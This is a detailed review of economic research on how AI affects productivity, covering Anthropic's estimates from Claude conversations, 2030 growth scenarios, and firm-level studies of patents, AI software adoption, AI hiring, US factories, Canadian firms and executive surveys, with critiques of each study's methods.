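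The two methods give nearly the same answer for small savings, but the logarithm makes a big difference for large ones. Acemoglu multiplies by the fraction of cost saved, so an 80% saving would count as 0.8 in his formula but counts as 1.6 in Anthropic's. The larger number is right if customers buy so much more of the cheaper work that total spending on it stays the same. A firm that saves 80% of the time on a tenth of its work can cut its labour costs by at most 8%, unless it has a use for five times as much of that work.

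The time estimates are the weakest part of the method. To test them, Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate how long 1,000 software tasks had taken, using only their titles and descriptions. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude did nearly as well as the developers, but the test covers only the time that work takes without AI, and nobody checked the estimates of how long people spent with Claude.

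Claude also had no information about what happened after a conversation ended. If users then checked, corrected or rewrote the output, the true saving was smaller, but Tamkin and McCrory have no data on how long this took. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, and the user then spends half an hour checking the result. The saving falls from 80% to 47%, and the gain in the formula falls by about 60%, from 1.6 to 0.63. Randomised trials, which can count this extra time, have mostly found savings of 14 to 56%, and some have found that AI slowed people down.

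Anthropic revised the estimate in January 2026, using a million conversations. To allow for failures, its researchers multiplied the gain on each task by the share of attempts in which Claude succeeded, as judged by Claude. The estimated boost to labour productivity growth fell to 1.2 percentage points a year based on use of the website, and 1.0 based on use by businesses that connect to the models through their own software. When the researchers also assumed that the tasks AI doesn't speed up hold back the others, the estimates fell to 0.8 and 0.6. If workers could easily switch to the tasks that AI speeds up most, the boost before allowing for failures would be 2.2 to 2.6 points.

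A footnote in the January report casts more doubt on the 1.8-point estimate than any of these adjustments. The researchers included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced their earlier result. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. The estimate is therefore not very precise, since an arbitrary decision about rare tasks can almost triple it.

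Users also choose what to bring to Claude. A lawyer might ask it to draft a routine contract and write difficult ones without help, yet the calculation applies the saving on the routine contract to all contract drafting in the economy. Anthropic acknowledges this selection. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, lists it as one of three likely reasons why Claude's conversations show work going 9 to 12 times faster, when the experiments that Acemoglu used found it going 1.2 to 1.6 times faster. Another is that Claude is judging its own usefulness. The third is that the models have improved, in which case the true figure lies somewhere between the two estimates.

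Adhikari attributes almost all of the sixteenfold gap between Acemoglu's TFP estimate and Anthropic's to these speeds. That overlooks Acemoglu's multiplication by 23% to account for profitability. Anthropic makes no such adjustment, reasoning that people wouldn't use Claude for a task if it weren't worthwhile. Dropping the 23% makes Acemoglu's result more than four times as large, which closes about half of the gap in logarithms. Anthropic's reasoning is sound for the conversations it observed, but it doesn't show that the same tasks would be worth doing with AI at every firm that hasn't tried.

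### Three scenarios for 2030

In their September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues, working with McCrory, treat the conversation data far more cautiously. Their gains per task start at about a quarter of the 1.6 from Claude conversations, in line with field trials and the experience of leading firms. Cutting Anthropic's original estimate by the same proportion would leave about 0.45 points a year of labour productivity growth, or under 0.3 points of TFP, even with universal adoption.

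They also separate what AI can do from how much people use it. They estimate that in mid-2026, AI affected tasks that made up 14% of the economy's work, and people used it about 10% of the time they did those tasks, so AI took part in about 1.4% of all work. The scenarios differ in how fast these numbers grow.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
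| How often people use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving in cost each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The saving per task in the modest scenario is almost the same as Acemoglu's 27%, and even in the extreme scenario it is smaller than Claude's 2025 self-reported figure of 80%. In the extreme scenario, AI changes 30% of work by 2030, the same share that Aghion and Bunel forecast.

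GDP rises much more than TFP in every scenario because firms build more capital to do the automated work. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. AI's contribution to TFP growth in that scenario also increases over time, averaging about 0.5 percentage points a year but reaching 1.3 points in the final year.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, and until mid-2026 their GDP paths were within a few tenths of a percent of one another. Weak productivity data so far are therefore consistent with any of them. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults. The median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario, but the survey measures people's expectations, not what AI will do.

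Faster research adds little in their model. Research spending rises from 3.5% of GDP in 2024 to 4.1% in 2030 with or without AI, so AI increases research only by making the economy larger. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up about a third higher than without AI. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10%, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. The increase takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is just 0.6% larger.

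This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI or help it automate more tasks. Any speed-up from AI improving itself has to be added to the scenarios by hand, as a larger saving per task. The model therefore can't produce the runaway growth that some economists think possible, and Korinek and colleagues say their figures for innovation are probably a lower bound.

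### How soon the gains could arrive

Moll and Imas argue that AI will affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they borrow from Milton Friedman's description of monetary policy. They are arguing against predictions of double-digit growth, such as the 10 to 15% a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested. For that to happen, they say, five conditions would all have to hold:

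- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

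Moll and Imas doubt that they will. Moll has bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

They also recommend thinking about how rich a country will be in fifteen years before thinking about its growth rate. To be twice as rich by then, a country must grow by 4.7% a year, though doubling may sound like a cautious forecast for a revolutionary technology. If growth starts at today's 2% and rises gradually, it must exceed 4.7% in the later years.

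Economists who emphasise long lags can still expect far larger gains than Acemoglu does. If AI took twenty years to reach the 30% of work that Aghion and Bunel expect it to reach in ten, their annual TFP gain would halve to 0.34 points, still five times Acemoglu's. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5% a year reasonable, which is 2 to 3 points above the recent trend. With capital's share at 0.3, that implies about 1.4 to 2.1 points a year of extra TFP growth, more than the top of Aghion and Bunel's range. Moll and Imas stress that they aren't making a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

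Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. More capable models may therefore not reduce the disagreement among economists.

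## The case that firms investing in AI already gain: patents, publications and hiring

The forecasts described so far are mostly about future gains, but other economists look for gains that firms have already made. Companies rarely report whether they work with AI, so these researchers rely on indirect signs, such as the AI inventions a firm patents, the AI software it installs, the scientists it hires, or the AI skills in its employees' CVs. Most of these studies find that TFP rises by several percent at firms that invest in AI.

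Patents, publications and hiring measure different aspects of a firm's AI investment, since a firm can use AI without inventing any. Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that researchers can reach different conclusions just because their data measure different things.

### Firms that patent AI inventions

Lee Branstetter, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, and several co-authors trained machine-learning programs to recognise AI inventions from the text of US patents, then linked the patents to Census Bureau records on the firms that own them. An early version of this work, *Quantifying the impact of AI on productivity and labor demand*, by Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues, followed firms from 1997 to 2016, long before businesses used generative AI widely. It found higher revenue per employee at firms that invented AI technology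 but had no TFP result yet.

*Quantifying the Impact of AI Innovation and Diffusion* (Branstetter and Hovy, 2024) estimates what happens when a firm gets its first AI patent and as it accumulates more. It uses a fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself in other years and so removes any constant differences between firms.

| Outcome | After the first AI patent | As the stock of AI patents grows |
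|---|---|---|
| Output per employee | +27.2% | +14.8% |
| Value added per employee | +22.5% | +10.4% |
| TFP | +8.3% | +5.65% |

Value added per employee rises nearly three times as much as TFP, presumably because workers also have more equipment, as they did at the trench-digging firm that bought an excavator.

Branstetter and Hovy also paired each AI inventor with similar firms in its industry that had no AI patents, and compared how they changed after the inventor's first AI patent. Employment grew 13.8% more at the inventors, and revenue per employee grew 16.4% more. This design is more convincing because it accounts for industry-wide changes, but their TFP figures come only from the fixed-effects model. In *The Impact of AI Invention*, a short summary of the project, Branstetter puts the TFP gain at 6 to 8% and concedes that he can't confirm that AI invention caused it. A firm whose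 management was improving might well have started inventing AI and become more productive at the same time.

The TFP figures also cover only manufacturing. *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, by Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues, uses the Census Bureau's two surveys of manufacturers for TFP, but its revenue and employment figures cover all industries. An 8% gain at inventive manufacturers is weak evidence of the gains at banks, law firms or software companies, where generative AI can do more of the work.

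AI patents are also hard to identify. The team's original programs found 52,896 AI-related patents through 2018 at 95% confidence, and 146,952 at 70% confidence. An earlier search by keyword and patent class had found fewer than 14,000 up to 2014, while the US patent office's machine-learning method finds far more than the team does. The team has since built a new classifier with the help of language models and applied it to 7.3 million patents granted from 1990 to 2024. It has not finished repeating the Census analysis with the new list, so its latest Census estimate for a first AI patent is still 8.3%.

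Using the new list, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gain for publicly traded companies. *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* matched each firm that filed a first AI patent with a similar firm that had none. The two groups had followed parallel paths for the previous five years. Five years after filing, the patenting firms had 25 to 30% more value added than their matches, after adjusting for capital, employees and research spending, which is in effect a TFP gain.

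Some of the gap between 8% and 25 to 30% may come from how value added was calculated. Value added should include wages, but Baviskar and colleagues subtract the cost of goods sold from sales, and their appendix subtracts overheads as well. Companies record most of their wages under those two headings, so what remains is closer to profit. Suppose a firm has sales of 100, pays 50 for materials and 35 in wages, and keeps 15. If sales rise to 103 with no change in costs, value added rises by 6%, from 50 to 53, but profit rises by 20%, from 15 to 18. The 25 to 30% may therefore greatly overstate the gain in efficiency.

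### Firms that install AI software

In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu treat patents as a result of using AI. They study 2,600 US public companies outside finance that each filed at least one patent between 2011 and 2021. Using a commercial database of which technology products each company site installed and when, they date a firm's adoption from its first AI product at any site, such as Google's TensorFlow or Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. The first firms adopted AI in 2016, and 518 firms (20%) had done so by 2021. These products are tools for building machine-learning systems, so the results are mainly about predictive AI, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

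This method gives an adoption date, which a measure of a firm's exposed tasks can't provide. But it is crude, because a whole company counts as an adopter if one site has one machine-learning package, and the date doesn't measure how much anyone used it.

To estimate the effects, they group adopters by year of adoption and compare each group with firms that had not adopted by then, for up to five years before and after adoption. They then combine the groups. This avoids a known problem with simpler methods, which can compare later adopters with early adopters that may still be changing because of AI.

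Three years after adopting AI, firms file about 19% more patents than comparison firms, after accounting for the difference between the two groups before adoption. The quality of their patents also improves by several standard measures. Other patents cite them more often, after adjusting for field and filing year. They draw on a wider range of technologies, and a wider range of later patents builds on them. They also contain about 17% more claims, the statements that define what a patent protects. Adopters also spend more on research, but that doesn't fully explain the increase in patents, because they get about 18% more patents per research dollar.

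Acharya and colleagues calculate each firm's TFP as the value added that its capital and employees don't explain, after removing the average for its industry in that year. The estimated gains in log TFP one, two and three years after adoption are 0.082, 0.080 and 0.093, an average of 0.085, or about 8.87%. Neither employment nor capital rises noticeably, and operating costs don't fall as a share of sales. Acharya and colleagues conclude that AI raises productivity mainly by improving research.

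The study reports that TFP is already about 8.5% higher one year after adoption, but patents don't rise significantly until the second year, and new products usually take longer still. Better research may explain some of the later gain, but the early part must come from something else, perhaps AI in everyday operations or a change in management that led the firm to buy the software. The study acknowledges that such a change could raise both adoption and innovation, so it also uses firms' earlier hiring links to universities strong in AI as an instrumental variable, and the results hold.

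Adopters had lower average TFP than firms that never adopted, and spent less on research. This counts against the simplest selection explanation, that the most productive firms bought AI first. Firms may still have adopted AI when they were about to improve.

#### From 8.87% at adopters to 0.61% in the aggregate

Acharya and colleagues then use Hulten's theorem to estimate the effect on the whole economy, weighting firms by their value added as a share of GDP. Adopters account for 8.72% of GDP and the other firms in the sample for 9.89%. TFP at the non-adopters fell by about 0.7% around the time that others adopted, possibly because they lost business to them. The 0.085 measures how far adopters moved ahead of these firms, so the 0.7% fall has to come off both groups:

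0.0872 × 0.085 = 0.0074, the adopters' lead

(0.0872 + 0.0989) × (−0.007) = −0.0013, the fall that affects both groups

0.0074 − 0.0013 = 0.0061, a gain in aggregate TFP of about 0.61%

The paper describes 0.61% as the contribution in "a representative post-adoption year" and compares it with Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points a year. However, 0.61% is a level effect, while the forecast is for annual growth. Each of the three yearly estimates measures TFP against its level before adoption, and they show a gain of 8 or 9% that arrives early and then stays about the same. If adopters gained that much every year, they would be roughly 16% ahead after two years. Spread over the six years in which these firms adopted, 0.61% comes to about 0.1 points a year, the same as the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for generative AI.

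That is still a substantial gain from companies that produce less than a tenth of GDP, and it is close to what Acemoglu expects from all AI in ten years. Acharya and colleagues call their figure conservative because it leaves out customers' gains from buying cheaper inputs from adopters. But they also assume that nothing happened at the firms outside the sample, which produce more than 80% of GDP. If some of those firms lost business to adopters too, the true figure would be lower, which is why differences between firms do not simply sum to a national total.

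### Firms that hire the students of leading AI scientists

Many firms that use AI well never patent anything, particularly in services. Counting the AI papers a firm publishes is another way to find them, but a firm could have a strong research group and still publish few papers. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a working paper that tracks 42,000 AI researchers through US Census records, finds that those who move to industry publish less and patent more. No study appears to have linked the number of AI papers a firm publishes to its TFP.

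Baviskar and colleagues ranked scientists in ten subfields of AI by how often other researchers cite their work, and selected about 2,000 from the top 0.2%, whom they call "immortals". They used dissertations, CVs and laboratory websites to identify about 22,000 of these scientists' doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who worked in the United States. Online career profiles showed which public companies hired these trainees between 1990 and 2024.

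The regression estimates how a firm's value added changes with the number of these graduates it has hired, holding constant its capital, employees and research spending, and controlling for fixed differences between firms, industries and years. The main estimate is an elasticity of 0.10, so 1% more graduates is associated with 0.10% more value added. The elasticity is 0.13 in advanced manufacturing and 0.09 in information services.

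Baviskar and colleagues say that doubling the number of graduates raises value added by 6.2 to 13%, but this applies the elasticity directly to a doubling. The formula gives a range of 4.4% (2^0.062 − 1) to 9.4% (2^0.13 − 1). Doubling also means hiring one more such graduate at a company that has one, but several hundred more at a technology giant that has several hundred.

The paper's estimates don't support its further claims that the effects strengthen over time and are particularly large in information services. The elasticity is 0.102 for the current number of graduates and 0.087 for the previous year's number, and it is lower in information services than in manufacturing.

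The large gains may partly reflect how the regression measures labour. It counts every employee as one unit, so a leading AI researcher counts the same as a receptionist. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* finds that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. If these scientists produce more because they are unusually skilled, their extra output is a return to expensive labour, but the regression includes it in TFP.

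Firms that hire these graduates are already larger, more profitable and more research-intensive than others. The estimated elasticity falls from 0.28 to 0.11 when the regression controls for capital and employees. Baviskar and colleagues don't control for management quality, which might also matter. However, future hires do not predict current productivity, as they would if firms hired AI researchers after a period of strong performance. Baviskar and colleagues describe the link as strong evidence, but not proof, that hiring caused the gains.

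### Firms that employ more AI workers

Elite researchers are a small part of the AI workforce. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, count all employees with AI skills. They scored each skill in 180 million job advertisements by how often it appears alongside machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. They then searched the career histories of 535 million people for the highest-scoring skills to calculate the share of AI workers at each US public company.

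Babina and colleagues compared the change in each firm's AI share from 2010 to 2018 with the change in its results over the same period. Measuring long-run changes suits a technology that firms adopt slowly. A rise in the AI share one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ) above average was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value. Sales and employment grew by almost the same proportion, so sales per worker hardly changed. Babina and colleagues also found no link between the rise in AI share and TFP.

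Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI grew but did not become more efficient. These firms registered more trademarks and more patents on new products, but not more patents on production processes, which suggests that they used AI to develop things to sell rather than to cut costs. The results held when Babina and colleagues used an instrumental variable based on firms' links to universities strong in AI, which Acharya and colleagues later used too.

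This earlier result is the main evidence in these studies against a productivity gain from predictive AI. It is hard to attribute to poor measurement, because the same data on AI workers strongly predict sales growth. It also conflicts with the patent studies for much of the same period, perhaps partly because patents identify the few firms that invent AI, while CVs also identify firms that only use it.

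#### The gains after 2018

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, apply a similar measure to more recent data, counting workers with skills in machine learning, generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). They now find that AI investment goes with faster TFP growth in recent years but not in the previous decade.

From 2018 to 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew faster by one standard deviation also had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker, according to Long (2026) in *Fact of the Week*, a series from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. These differences equal 1.25 and 1.03 points a year. Acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and pandemic shocks do not explain the results.

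By the growth-accounting equation, a TFP gain larger than the gain per worker means that capital per worker grew more slowly at the firms investing in AI. With capital's share at 0.3, the difference would be about 4 percentage points over the six years:

6.2 = 7.5 + 0.3 × (−4.3)

This is only approximate, because sales are not value added, but it points the opposite way from the capital deepening that Aldasoro and colleagues inferred at European firms.

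#### Organization capital

Babina, He and Jiang attribute the gains to organization capital, the lasting knowledge that belongs to a firm and that its people acquire by doing the work. It exists in the firm's systems, data and procedures, so it survives when employees leave. Suppose an insurer hires two AI specialists. One answers managers' questions about last month's claims. The other builds a system that uses twenty years of claims files to flag suspicious new ones. Both are useful, but only the second adds to organization capital, because the system will make every claims handler more productive next year.

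To measure this, Babina and colleagues classified jobs by whether their descriptions involve building organization capital. Long reports that 58% of AI jobs do, compared with 31% of other jobs, and that the productivity gains come from those AI jobs, not the others. Babina writes on the University of Maryland's website that the gains build up over several years and are especially strong at firms that started with little organization capital, perhaps because they had the most left to organize.

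The mechanism also suggests a partial reason for the earlier lack of gains. The share of AI jobs that build organization capital rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024. That is a modest change, and if half already did so in 2010, some gain should have appeared by 2018. The small number of AI workers seems a better explanation. The share of AI jobs grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018, so firms began the decade with very few AI workers, and a one-standard-deviation difference between firms probably meant far fewer people than it did later. The technology also improved, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

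If Babina and colleagues are right about the mechanism, these gains could be the rising part of a productivity J-curve. The insurer paid its second specialist for years to build the claims system and recorded the salary as an ordinary cost, so the later TFP gain is partly a return on that spending.

These results don't show that adding AI workers caused the growth. A company that expects to do well can afford to hire AI specialists, and controlling for its earlier productivity trend doesn't account for what its managers knew about the future. The organization-capital result makes that explanation somewhat less likely, because if spare money explained the hiring, the gains would probably not be limited to AI jobs that build lasting systems.

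### Generative AI patents

These studies provide little evidence on generative AI specifically, and no study appears to have estimated the effect of generative-AI patents on TFP. One reason is that a patent usually takes two to three years to be granted. Acharya and colleagues stop at 2021 because of this delay, and many inventions from the first years after ChatGPT have only recently entered the data. Baviskar and colleagues' new list runs to 2024, but they are still sorting its patents into subfields.

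The closest evidence concerns the value of AI patents in general. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non IT Firms* reports, based on stock market valuations of companies outside the IT industry, that AI patents are worth about 6% more than other patents. A patent can be worth more because it makes production more efficient or because it keeps competitors away from a profitable product, but only the gain in efficiency would raise TFP in the sense of more output from the same inputs.

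Of the data in these studies that estimate TFP, the CVs used by Babina, He and Jiang show most directly which firms employ people with generative-AI skills. But the paper gives a single estimate for 2018 to 2024, and businesses didn't use the technology widely in the first four of those six years, so the estimate can't show how much of the 7.5 points came from the last two.

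## The case that gains are delayed or absent: factories and executive surveys

Most studies that find productivity gains follow large listed companies or firms that invent AI. Studies of more ordinary firms are less encouraging. US factories that used more AI were less productive, Canadian firms that adopted it showed no clear change, and most executives in four countries report that AI has made no difference to their firm's productivity.

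McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau on the factory study, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They think the factories are at the bottom of a productivity J-curve. One of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, also co-wrote the research on the J-curve.

### US factories

In a 2021 Census survey, plant managers reported whether they used AI for six purposes, including quality control, production scheduling and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used some AI, but only about 8% of production relied on it. The survey came before ChatGPT, so the results are about predictive AI. McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index and estimated how productivity changes when a plant's AI use rises by one standard deviation.

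After adjusting for plant size, industry, management practices, workers' education, plant age and capital, higher AI use is associated with 1.33% lower TFP, an estimate that is barely statistically significant. Without these adjustments, plants one standard deviation higher on the AI index had about 10% more value added than plants with similar data-analysis tools. Adjusting for size and industry alone removes nearly all of that advantage, because big plants use more AI.

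McElheran and colleagues argue that the true loss is probably larger, because well-run plants are more likely to adopt AI and their good performance would hide some of the damage. But in their data, among otherwise similar plants, those with lower labour productivity in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021, though the link is statistically weak. If struggling plants turned to AI, some of the 1.33% loss may reflect a weakness they already had.

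A second comparison partly addresses this problem by following about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. McElheran and colleagues assume that almost no firm used AI in 2012, so they can compare each firm with itself before and after adoption. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a TFP loss of about 1.9%. Firms that were starting to decline might have bought AI in response, and this method can't detect that. Still, the two methods use different data and both find a loss of 1 to 2%, so this is the most reliable estimate in the paper.

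### The 44% estimate

The paper's most striking result is a TFP loss of about 44%, estimated with an instrumental variable, a source of variation in AI use that should affect productivity only through AI. The instrument is whether managers said a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Twelve percent did, and the other plants used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations. McElheran and colleagues argue that AI expertise has little to do with how well a plant is otherwise run. Most plant managers had been in their jobs for over five years, so their firms probably hadn't hired them for their knowledge of AI.

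The plants that didn't report a lack of expertise were less productive. Their value added was about 6% lower, or 0.064 in logarithms, after adjusting for size and other characteristics. Dividing this by the difference in AI use gives the effect of one standard deviation more AI:

0.0639 ÷ 0.0827 = 0.77

A fall of 0.77 in log labour productivity is a 54% loss. The same calculation for TFP, which also adjusts for capital, gives a 44% loss.

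The observed difference in TFP between the two groups is therefore only about 5%, and the division scales it up twelvefold. This is valid if AI is the only reason for the difference. But the division also scales up the effect of any other cause, so a 1% productivity difference unrelated to AI would appear as a loss of about 11%.

Such a difference is quite likely. The shares of managers naming each obstacle add up to about 100%, which suggests that each manager named one main obstacle. Cost was the most common, at 43%, and 28% saw no use for AI in their business. Managers who named expertise instead had presumably found a use for AI and could afford it, so their plants may be better businesses. If so, the other plants would be less productive with or without AI.

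McElheran and colleagues check for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant. The instrument doesn't predict AI use in either group, so any productivity difference there must have some other cause. They find differences of only 2% and 1%, neither statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the 6% difference found in the full sample.

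Even if the instrument is valid, McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% loss only to plants whose AI use depended on having the expertise, which they estimate at about 3% of the sample. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised, so they had reasons to use AI but probably lacked good data for it. The loss disappears when the instrument is instead a manager's statement that AI is already widely used at the plant. The 44% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%.

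### What adjustment costs a factory

McElheran and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to adjustment costs, the output and money that a firm loses while it reorganises its work around a new technology. Mismeasured intangible capital could also produce a J-curve, but that dip would be partly an accounting error, whereas adjustment costs are real losses.

They give the example of a production line whose settings are chosen by an AI system. To find the best settings, the system has to try some that work badly, so the plant loses output while the system learns. Managers who don't yet trust the system may run a backup line, or keep more half-finished goods in stock in case something goes wrong. Estimates from the same instrument fit this account. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, had more industrial robots and employed fewer people. The sizes of these effects are as doubtful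 as the 44%, but their directions are what one would expect from a plant that is reorganising.

AI may also disrupt methods that already worked. Many US factories use lean production, in which a plant responds to actual orders, keeps little stock and relies on workers to notice problems. Predictive AI is better suited to plants that forecast demand and produce for stock. McElheran and colleagues cite research at a car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the line. Managers who install automatic monitoring may stop using the whiteboards and lose the workers' knowledge.

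Something like this seems to have happened at older plants. The instrumental-variable estimate is a TFP loss of about two-thirds at plants more than 25 years old, while younger plants show no significant loss. The older plants also abandoned some management practices. Their frontline workers reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets.

McElheran and colleagues calculate that worse management explains half of the TFP loss at older plants. One standard deviation more AI lowers an older plant's management score by 0.83 standard deviations. An earlier experiment in Indian factories found that one standard deviation better management raised log TFP by 0.477. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.40 in log TFP, or a loss of about a third. The calculation assumes that American plants lose as much by dropping these practices as Indian plants gained by adopting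 them.

#### Gains at sister plants

McElheran and colleagues estimate that a plant's labour productivity was about 40% higher when other plants in the same firm used AI, perhaps because firms share what their AI systems learn. If so, a study of single plants would miss part of the benefit, which could help explain why studies of large companies find gains.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of losses. The instrument is the number of other plants in the firm that don't report a lack of AI expertise, which rises with the number of plants the firm owns. The regression adjusts for whether a firm has more than one plant, but apparently not for how many it has. Some of the 40% may therefore reflect the higher productivity of big firms.

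### The recovery and the firms that did not survive

The evidence for the rising part of the J-curve is the growth of the same manufacturing firms between 2017 and 2021. For each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017, employment grew 0.8% more over the four years, sales 0.5% more and labour productivity 0.3% more. McElheran and colleagues interpret this as firms recovering from the initial loss.

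If so, they had not recovered far. The 0.3% gain is less than a fifth of the 1.9% loss in the years to 2017, although the two figures measure slightly different things. The data fit a dip and the start of a rise, but they don't cover the stage when firms exceed their old productivity. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify the turning point, partly because they don't know which year each firm adopted AI.

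They report faster growth at younger businesses, with labour productivity growing by roughly 2% more. That figure applies only to a firm one year old, because in the regression the gain shrinks with the logarithm of age:

gain = 0.0197 − 0.0051 × ln(age)

By this formula, a ten-year-old firm gains 0.8% and a 25-year-old firm, about the average age in the sample, gains 0.3%. The gain falls to zero for a firm about 46 years old.

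These growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021. If AI drove some firms out of business, even a few such closures could account for the estimated gain. Suppose that AI had no effect on average, but one adopter in every hundred lost 34% of its productivity and then closed. The 99 survivors would show an average gain of 0.34%, the same as the estimate. McElheran and colleagues don't report whether AI users closed more often than other firms. They concede that selection probably biases the later growth estimates upward to some extent, and that the long-term effects "could be less rosy".

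No study on this scale appears to have measured how generative AI affects TFP in factories. The effect could be quite different, because a chatbot needs no new robots or sensors and doesn't change how a production line runs, which also limits how much it can help a factory.

### Listed manufacturers in China

Gao and Feng (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *AI-Driven Productivity Gains*, a study of 2,899 listed Chinese manufacturers from 2010 to 2021. They report that every 1% increase in "AI penetration" raises TFP by 14.2%.

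AI penetration is a count of keywords in the management discussion section of a company's annual report, divided by the section's length. Some keywords, such as "machine learning" and "face recognition", are clearly about AI. Others are "integration", "automatic control" and "CNC", or computer numerical control, which manufacturers have used to run machine tools for decades. A company that wrote about its new CNC lathes would therefore count as using AI. The measure also depends on what managers choose to tell investors.

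The regression estimates how TFP changes when penetration rises by one whole unit, so the 14.2% can't be the effect of a 1% increase in keywords. If it were, a company that doubled its keywords would raise its TFP by 1,420%, even without compounding. If the unit is a percentage point, a one-unit rise means one extra keyword in every hundred words of text, which is a big change for most companies.

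Gao and Feng try to establish causation with an instrumental variable, the revenue of the software industry in each company's region. They reason that manufacturers near a large software industry are better placed to use AI. But such regions may also have more skilled workers, better infrastructure and faster growth, all of which could raise productivity without AI. In the employment regressions, the estimate using the instrument is 18 times as large as the ordinary one, which suggests that it includes much more than the effect of AI.

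Gao and Feng's study is reasonable evidence that Chinese manufacturers that write more about automation are more productive. This is consistent with US data, in which AI users also looked more productive until McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry. Gao and Feng's ordinary regression controls for fixed differences between companies, but a company that is doing well can both buy modern equipment and write about it.

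### Canadian firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2021

*Waiting for Takeoff* (Vu, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, compares Canadian firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. Vu and colleagues linked a compulsory government technology survey to tax records and calculated each firm's TFP. More than 2,000 firms answered the survey in both 2019 and 2021, so they could identify the ones that adopted AI in between.

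Adopters had 10 to 35% higher TFP than other firms in every year of the data, including the years before they adopted. Vu and colleagues found no significant link between adoption and TFP growth in most of their models, and concluded that adoption didn't make these already productive firms improve any faster. The data end in 2022, at most two years after adoption and before businesses widely used generative AI.

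The paper's main model compares the change at adopters with the change at other firms, and its results are erratic. Relative TFP growth at adopters is significantly higher in 2020 and significantly lower in 2021 and 2022. It is also significantly higher in 2017, before any of them had adopted AI. This suggests that the two groups were already on different paths, which undermines the comparison. The significance tests also sort firms into only three groups by size, so the "significant" results could easily be noise.

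Vu and colleagues' other models are also too imprecise to show that AI had no effect. One estimates that adoption raised the level of TFP by 0.26 in logarithms, or about 30%, but even this isn't statistically significant, so the model can't rule out the 8 or 9% gain that Acharya and colleagues found at US companies. The most precise estimate is for the typical adopter, whose annual TFP growth changed by somewhere between about −1 and +3 percentage points. The study is good evidence against a very large immediate gain, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

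### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) directly asked almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia what AI had done at their own firms. For the resulting paper, *Firm Data on AI*, they used existing business surveys, three of them run by central banks, whose staff usually recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them. This helps to exclude the impostors who often answer paid online surveys.

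Unlike the factory and Canadian data, these answers cover the generative AI period. The most common use was writing text with large language models, which 41% of firms did. About 30% used machine learning to process data.

| | US | Britain | Germany | Australia | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Firms reporting no effect on productivity in the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
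| Expected productivity gain over the next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The first version of the paper, in February 2026, reported that over 80% of firms had seen no effect. Yotzov and colleagues revised this to 89% in March. If only firms that use AI reported an effect, about one in six of those firms has seen one.

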